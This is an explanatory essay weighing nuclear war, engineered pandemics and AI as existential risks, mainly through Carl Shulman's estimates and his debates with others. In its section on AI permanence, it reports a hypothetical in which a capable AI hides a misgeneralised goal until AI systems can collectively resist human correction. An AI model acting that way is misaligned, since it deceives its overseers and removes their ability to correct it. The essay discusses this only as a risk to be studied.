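With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance of extinction rises to 45%, but it is hard to believe that groups so large would nearly always die out. The assumption that the groups' fates are independent is weaker, because a nuclear winter affects every group at once. If there were a 1% chance of something killing all of them, the chance of extinction would be at least 1% however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that linked fates would raise her figures, but answers that almost any catastrophe would damage some regions much less than others.

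Most people alive today could not feed themselves without shops. More than 100 men of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, and everyone else would have what Rodriguez calls a grace period, living on leftover goods while they learned to feed themselves. The leftovers would last billions of people a year at most, or a much smaller population between a year and a decade or more. She expects violence over them. To test the worry about lost skills, she searched a popular survival handbook for the facts that would have saved Franklin's men and other lost explorers, and found almost all of them. She calls the study a first step and says that her supply figures rest on "particularly poor sources".

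The population could then regrow quickly by historical standards. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Rodriguez says that at the peak growth rate of the 1960s, 2.2% a year, a population grows tenfold in about a century, enough to make up a 90% loss. Recovery from a 99.999% loss would take about 1,200 years at 1% growth a year. In the slowest case discussed there, a 99.9% loss followed by 0.1% growth a year, recovery would take 7,000 years.

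Industry might take longer to recover than the population. It first appeared roughly 10,000 years after farming, and survivors would probably have that long to rebuild it. Denkenberger told Wiblin and Harris that a volcanic eruption big enough to block the sun happens about once every 100,000 to a million years. The chance of one during a 10,000-year recovery is between about 1% and 10%, and the eruption would not necessarily kill everyone. Collapse would be permanent only if something blocked recovery for far longer than any nuclear winter would last.

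### What could stop a recovery

Expert opinion varies too widely to give much guidance. Ord says in the 80,000 Hours compilation that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9%, while others put the chance of failure at 90%. He is reassured that civilization arose independently more than five times. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, replied that there has been only one industrial revolution. Having only one example is weaker evidence of difficulty than it sounds, because industry spread around the world too quickly for any other society to invent it independently. But it leaves nobody knowing how long a farming society typically takes to industrialize. Survivors would at least know that engines and vaccines were possible, and would have some of the books that explain them.

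The most substantial objection is that fuel would be harder to get. The first industrial societies grew on coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of it. Depleted metal ores matter less, because survivors could salvage refined steel and copper from ruined cities, but they couldn't salvage burned coal. They would have to use whatever open-pit mines were left, or rely on charcoal, water and wind, which would probably slow them down. Denkenberger thinks recovery would still be possible, but more difficult.

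He has also suggested obstacles to recovery that a nuclear war would not create by itself. A disease might wipe out the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize, although people in South America built civilizations on potatoes. Another disease might stop people from living close together. The climate might lose the stability it has had for the past 10,000 years. With further bad luck, any of these could follow a war that included biological weapons or came on top of other environmental damage.

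Culture is harder to assess. Denkenberger wonders whether the trauma would favour people who trusted nobody outside their families, so that large-scale cooperation never returned. Sociologists find that people tend to cooperate after disasters, but Rodriguez notes that those people could expect outside help. The Black Death is a closer comparison. European society survived the loss of about a third of its people, but the plague left farmland and buildings intact. Shulman is less optimistic about the values and institutions of a recovered world than about recovery itself.

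Even people who expect recovery are less sure of it than of survival. In the comments under *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, the post's author expects people to keep the most important survival technologies and regain the rest fairly quickly. A commenter replied that most kinds of collapse would probably not be permanent, but was "way less confident" about this than about some people surviving a war. Denkenberger calls himself "fairly optimistic" about recovery but does not think it is certain.

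### Denkenberger's one in a thousand

Denkenberger has turned this doubt into a rough number. He supposed a 10% chance that something blocks the sun this century, a 10% chance that civilization then collapses, and a 10% chance that it never recovers:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

He offered the figures as an illustration, and added that he did not think any of the ways recovery could fail was especially likely.

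Almost all of the first 10% has to come from nuclear war, since a sun-blocking eruption has at most about a 0.1% chance in a century. Denkenberger told Wiblin and Harris that a full-scale war would have about a 20% chance of causing global agricultural collapse. Rodriguez's rate implies a 32% chance of a war between the United States and Russia, and multiplying the two gives about 6%. Williams and Karger's survey of experts implies a lower rate, which gives about 1% and would cut the final answer to 1 in 10,000.

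The second factor may be too low. Denkenberger expects only about a tenth of humanity to survive on stored food, so a 90% chance that civilization continues is optimistic. Civilization might continue if Australia or Argentina kept its industry, but 50% would be easy to defend.

Shulman's argument mainly affects the third factor. If the winter passes and nothing else blocks progress, survivors have thousands of years to try to rebuild, and the chance that they never succeed could be well below 10%. Lowering it to 1% and leaving the other factors unchanged gives 1 in 10,000. Also raising the chance of collapse to 50% gives 1 in 2,000.

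The two men may disagree less about recovery than these totals suggest. Denkenberger's second and third factors together imply a 1% chance of permanent collapse once the sun is blocked, which could be what Shulman means by "low". But Denkenberger values food research partly as a way to reduce existential risk, while Shulman says in a comment under *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* that he would judge measures to protect developing neutral countries from nuclear winter mainly by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Denkenberger has estimated that work on these foods saves lives for $0.20 to $400 each, which Wiblin suspected was too optimistic. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, the work might be worth funding for the lives it would save.

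## Indirect harm, and why Shulman puts AI and biological risk first

If the survivors of a nuclear war would probably rebuild, most of the harm it could do to the long-run future must be indirect. Shulman takes that harm seriously, but when he considers future generations he still ranks AI first and biological risk second.

### Why an AI catastrophe could be permanent

Shulman gave his main reason in 2013. According to GiveWell's notes, he thought an AI catastrophe was especially likely to be existential because a dangerous AI would grow more capable over time, while a nuclear winter fades. People who had lost control to such an AI could not wait for the danger to pass.

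This reasoning assumes that an AI might act against people. Shulman and Thornley sketch how that could happen in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (last updated in 2025). Developers train an AI by rewarding some outputs over others, and it may learn a goal that earns rewards in training but differs from the one they intended. One model, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game, kept heading right after researchers moved the coin. Developers can correct a model like that, but a much more capable AI might hide its real goal until AI systems were collectively strong enough to resist correction. Competition adds to the danger, because the developer who most underestimates the risk is the most likely to go ahead.

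Grilo takes the point about permanence further. If an asteroid killed every human, he argues, another species as capable as humans would probably evolve. He assumes this would take 132 million years on average and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion, so the chance that it never happens is

e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000

An AI that had killed everyone would presumably stay in control and prevent this. The 1 in 2,000 figure deserves little weight, because Grilo based the average on a single case, the 66 million years since the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. But his contrast with AI does not depend on the exact number.

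Published estimates of the three risks differ widely in size.

| Risk | Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe in a century | Another estimate cited by Shulman and Thornley |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment (median machine learning researcher) |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 2% for extinction by 2100 (median in a 2008 conference survey) |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 5% for a full-scale war in a century, survivable or not (Ord) |

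Ord's two nuclear figures imply that about one full-scale war in 50 would end in existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a full-scale war at around 3%. They describe Ord's estimate of 5% as roughly in line with other published estimates, but they also cite Rodriguez's rate for nuclear exchanges, which implies 32% over a century. Some of that gap may arise because a nuclear exchange need not become a full-scale war. Shulman and Thornley say their view of AI's existential risk is close to Ord's.

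Shulman's other reason in 2013 was that extra effort on nuclear weapons might achieve less. Governments were already spending billions of dollars a year on the problem and were willing to use sanctions or even war to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. Further spending might therefore bring diminishing returns, and some policies could raise the risk. Asteroids were an easier case for lobbying, because governments only had to pay for more of a known method and bad policy could not make an impact more likely.

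Private funding is much smaller. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the charity Founders Pledge, told 80,000 Hours that spending on reducing the risks of nuclear war came to perhaps $32 million a year, a figure that must leave out government programmes. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* argues that donors have probably neglected some good opportunities. This is compatible with Shulman's view, since a field can receive billions and still have good projects that lack money.

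### Accidents with biological weapons

A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is the risk of a natural, accidental or deliberate pandemic severe enough to be a global catastrophe. Shulman published two posts about such risks on his blog on 15 October 2020. In *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release* (2020), he estimates how often a large weapons programme would infect its own staff.

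He starts from a US government institute whose laboratories recorded 3 accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 317 person-years, or about one infection per 100 person-years. He applies this rate to the Soviet programme, the largest known, over 20 years. The lower figure counts only about 10,000 scientists, and the higher one assumes a total staff of 50,000:

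10,000 × 20 = 200,000 person-years, or 2,000 infections

50,000 × 20 = 1,000,000 person-years, or 10,000 infections

Three infections are a small sample, and the true rate in the American laboratories could easily have been a fifth as high or three times as high. Soviet safety may also have been worse. In his memoir, Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, says he thinks accidents killed dozens of staff, perhaps more than 100, though Shulman warns that the memoir may be unreliable. In a review of 3,921 laboratory infections up to 1974, 4.2% were fatal. At that rate, 2,000 infections would have caused about 84 deaths and 10,000 about 420, so Alibek's estimate roughly fits the low end of Shulman's range.

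Shulman thinks the many accidents did not start more pandemics because nearly all the diseases in the Soviet programme could not spread widely from person to person. The few that could either had a vaccine or killed a fairly small share of the people they infected. He finds this unsurprising, because humanity could not have survived alongside many diseases that were both highly contagious and highly lethal. The programme tried to make deadly pandemic weapons, but 1980s biotechnology was not good enough. Some people suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but that disease was far less deadly than the weapons the programme sought.

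A future programme that succeeded would lose this protection. Shulman cites models in which 5% to 60% of laboratory infections with a new pandemic influenza would spread widely. At one infection per 100 person-years, that would mean a team of 100 starts a pandemic every 2 to 20 years on average. Tighter security could reduce the rate, but a disease with no vaccine might infect workers more often.

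Shulman thinks deliberate use is much less likely than an accidental release. Using a weapon that would devastate the attacker's own population makes sense only as national suicide. He takes the rate at which countries use nuclear weapons as an upper limit, and puts it at less than once in centuries for each nuclear power. The Soviet programme had several accidental releases into nearby communities in about a decade, so he estimates that accidents are at least ten times more likely.

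He therefore sees more value in preventing states from building such a programme. Safer laboratory equipment would also help, and independent researchers can develop it without access to a secret programme. He adds that no engineered pandemic has been seen, which is some evidence that no large programme has secretly succeeded in recent decades.

### How the biological danger could end

Shulman's other post, *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), argues that biological risk could be temporary. Genetic sequencing can detect a new disease because it reads whatever DNA or RNA is in a sample. Health agencies could monitor sewage and airports, and eventually the ventilation systems of individual buildings. Sequencing costs have fallen steeply, and Shulman thinks many countries will probably have the capacity they need by 2050. Knowing who is infected makes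 isolation far more effective. When the Italian town of Vò tested everyone for COVID-19, 3% were infected. The figure was 0.3% ten days later and then fell to zero.

The second defence is to shelter people in buildings like laboratories with the highest level of protection. Such laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot, while homes in San Francisco sell for about $1,000. Shulman guesses that some rich countries could do this given years of warning, but that it would take most of their economic output. He doubts that any country would spend so much on a speculative threat unless advanced AI and robotics first made it far richer.

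Both defences work against any pathogen and give little help to people trying to make one. Shulman thinks this matters because much biological research could also help attackers. If a technology has a 60% chance of doing some good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the possible benefit.

Surviving biological risk is worth far more if the risk is temporary. At a constant 0.05% chance of extinction a year, civilization would last 2,000 years on average. If the risk fell to nearly zero after a few dangerous decades, surviving those decades could secure a vastly longer future. But the physical defence depends on the wealth that Shulman expects from AI. Detection helps only if governments act on it, and their responses to COVID-19 varied greatly.

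### What a war could do to the survivors' world

In the comments under Grilo's 2024 post, Shulman agreed that nobody should focus on direct extinction, but said that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons comes from indirect harm. A war that destroyed the current nuclear powers could end international cooperation. Some good features of liberal democracy may have arisen partly by luck and might not return. A war could also release other weapons, including biological ones, while disrupting the defences against them.

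His main example concerns lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes practically permanent. Suppose a war with Russia largely destroyed the NATO economies and their semiconductor supply chains, even without causing a severe nuclear winter. China might then dominate the world just as someone was about to build AI as capable as people across most tasks. Shulman thinks this would greatly raise the chance of permanent totalitarianism, with one dictator's values overriding everyone else's.

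Grilo replied that the United States might attack China too, to avoid losing its dominant position. He pointed out that little research exists on how likely lock-in is, or on how much it would matter if China built advanced AI before the West. A paper on lock-in that Shulman co-wrote mostly argued that lock-in was feasible, without estimating its likelihood. Grilo said he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war causing an AI lock-in this century were below 1 in 100 million. Shulman answered that the paper did not express his full view, and that he does not consider lock-in remote if the Chinese Communist Party leads the development of advanced AI.

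Grilo's figure is hard to defend. If the chance of a full-scale war this century is 3%, the war would have to raise the chance of lock-in by less than 1 in 3 million. Nobody can be that sure about politics after the destruction of several great powers. If the war raised the chance by one percentage point, the indirect risk would be

0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300

With the same chance of war, the top of Oman's range gives a direct extinction risk of about 3 in a million, a hundred times smaller. The one percentage point is only an illustration, and the effect could also be the opposite, since destroying chip factories might delay advanced AI and give people more time to make it safe.

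Shulman's claim about biological weapons has weaker support. He thought an all-out war would greatly increase the chance that a hidden state programme would release its whole arsenal. Grilo asked for evidence, and Shulman's next reply did not address the question. His 2020 work partly supports the claim, because the Soviet Union did try to build such weapons and a country facing destruction might be willing to use them. But that work also treats the lack of visible accidents as evidence that no such arsenal exists today.

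Their other disagreement was about where to spend money. Grilo found it suspicious that projects chosen to limit a war's immediate damage would also be the best way to protect the long-run future. Funders associated with effective altruism had directed $15.3 million to nuclear risk, and he thought most of it was meant to limit near-term damage. He suggested studying totalitarianism directly, or looking for ways to make China more democratic. He also guessed that most of the risk of permanent global totalitarianism involves no major catastrophe. In support, he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the probability of an AI dystopia by 2050 at about five times that of an AI wiping out humanity. Those forecasts compare two AI outcomes, so they do not show how much a nuclear war would raise the chance of dystopia.

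Shulman was already allocating money much as Grilo would want. He said that for nuclear work not tied to AI, he had favoured spending less than 1% of the next money he would direct to AI, with that small share going to cheap opportunities and useful research. He thought the risks from AI were larger and nearer, and that extra effort on them would achieve more. Recent AI developments tended to lower the nuclear share further. Such choices can involve large sums, since Shulman has advised Open Philanthropy, a major grant-maker, according to the 2024 version of his paper with Thornley.

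Shulman allows that a very effective way to prevent nuclear war could do a great deal for future generations, although he considers such opportunities extremely scarce. It would also save so many people alive today that he thinks most of the money should come from the budget for saving present lives.

### Two ways to value prevention

Shulman judges catastrophes by two standards. If humanity would recover from a disaster, he counts the lives lost and the economic damage, much as he would for a charity that distributes bed nets. If the disaster would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, its importance depends mainly on how much one values future generations.

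Shulman and Thornley apply the first standard to governments. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war combine to a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. On these figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

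They propose a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion, and assume it would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies already put a value on preventing deaths, and at a low official figure of $7 million per life the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Treating the whole benefit as arriving after ten years, and discounting it at 7% a year, gives

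$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

So the programme would be worth its cost even if benefits to foreigners counted for nothing, and about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage point cut in risk, because Shulman and Thornley argue only that the programme would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 worlds like ours. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, and the programme would break even at about 0.06.

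The budget does not follow Shulman's ranking of risks. AI and nuclear risks get at most $10 billion each, while about $300 billion goes to biological defence, including a $122 billion network to monitor water for new pathogens. Biological defence needs expensive equipment across a whole country, while AI safety depends more on research. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by preventing outbreaks like COVID-19.

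Shulman made a simpler version of the argument in an October 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. At $4 million per life, saving every American is worth $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction this century is one in six, as Ord suggested, cutting that risk by a hundredth is worth about $2.2 trillion. Shulman thought well-spent money could return more than 1,000 times its cost, which implies the cut would cost only about $2 billion. The later paper's benefit-to-cost ratios range from 1.6 to about 20, but they cover a whole programme, and the cheapest measures could do much better than the average.

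He said governments neglect such measures because voters forget about rare disasters. Spending on flood defences rises after a flood and then fades, although the danger has not changed. He also said that some people, especially in the military, suspected that the astronomer Carl Sagan's politics had influenced his assumptions about nuclear winter, because Sagan had campaigned against nuclear weapons while warning of it. Shulman had recommended funding more research on nuclear winter. He especially valued critical work that would expose the theory if it were wrong, because policymakers would have more reason to trust the theory if it survived.

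If the aim is to save people alive today, the case for nuclear work is strong even on Shulman's assumptions. He expects fewer warheads to be used, a milder nuclear winter and more successful emergency measures than Rodriguez does, but his average estimate of deaths from a US-Russia war is still in the billions. *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)* finds that campaigning for smaller arsenals would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's recommended charities, even if the chance of success were a thousand times lower than estimated. By the report's own account, its estimate of that chance may be up to ten times too high, which would still leave a wide margin. But this finding does not show that a campaign would do more for future generations than work on AI.

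Shulman and Thornley do not want governments to use the second standard as their main guide. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should impose huge sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. Ord disagrees that concern for the future requires such sacrifices, since many moral views hold that ending humanity would be especially bad without making it outweigh everything else. He may be right, but his point does not settle how much a government should spend. Shulman and Thornley would allow some projects that mainly help future people, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, if citizens were willing to pay for them.

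### Does Shulman treat uncertainty unequally?

One objection, made in comments on the forum LessWrong in 2013, is that Shulman treats uncertainty about AI and about nuclear war unequally. He doubts that a nuclear war would kill everyone because nobody has shown how it would, but nobody has shown in detail how an AI would either. The objection has some force, since Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three and note that machine learning researchers gave implausibly different answers in an earlier survey when the wording changed slightly.

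The best reply is that two risks can be equally uncertain without being equally large. Time and distance limit the harm from a nuclear winter, but nothing comparable is known to limit an AI that is more capable than people and still improving. Shulman also allowed for unknowns in the nuclear case when he pressed Oman on the chance that the Toba comparison was wrong, and when he told Grilo that most of the existential risk was indirect.

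If Ord's 10% for AI is roughly right, AI ranks first even on pessimistic assumptions about nuclear war. At Shulman and Thornley's 3% chance of a full-scale war in a century, nuclear risk would be below 10% even if every such war ended in existential catastrophe. At Rodriguez's 32%, almost a third of wars would have to end that way to match AI risk. The case for ranking biological risk second is less secure, because at Rodriguez's rate nuclear war would match Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics if about one war in ten led to existential catastrophe, directly or indirectly.

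AI progress since these estimates has strengthened the case for putting AI first. The 2025 text still cites a survey estimate of even odds that AI will outperform people at every task by 2059, which now looks late. If such systems are ten years away instead of fifty, the chance of a US-Russia war before they arrive falls from about 17% to 4% at Rodriguez's rate. But a war in those ten years could decide who controls them. AI may also make war more likely if new technology leads a country to doubt that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike. Shulman and Thornley recommend keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, and Shulman told Grilo that AI developments might yet reveal an unusually effective way to prevent nuclear war.
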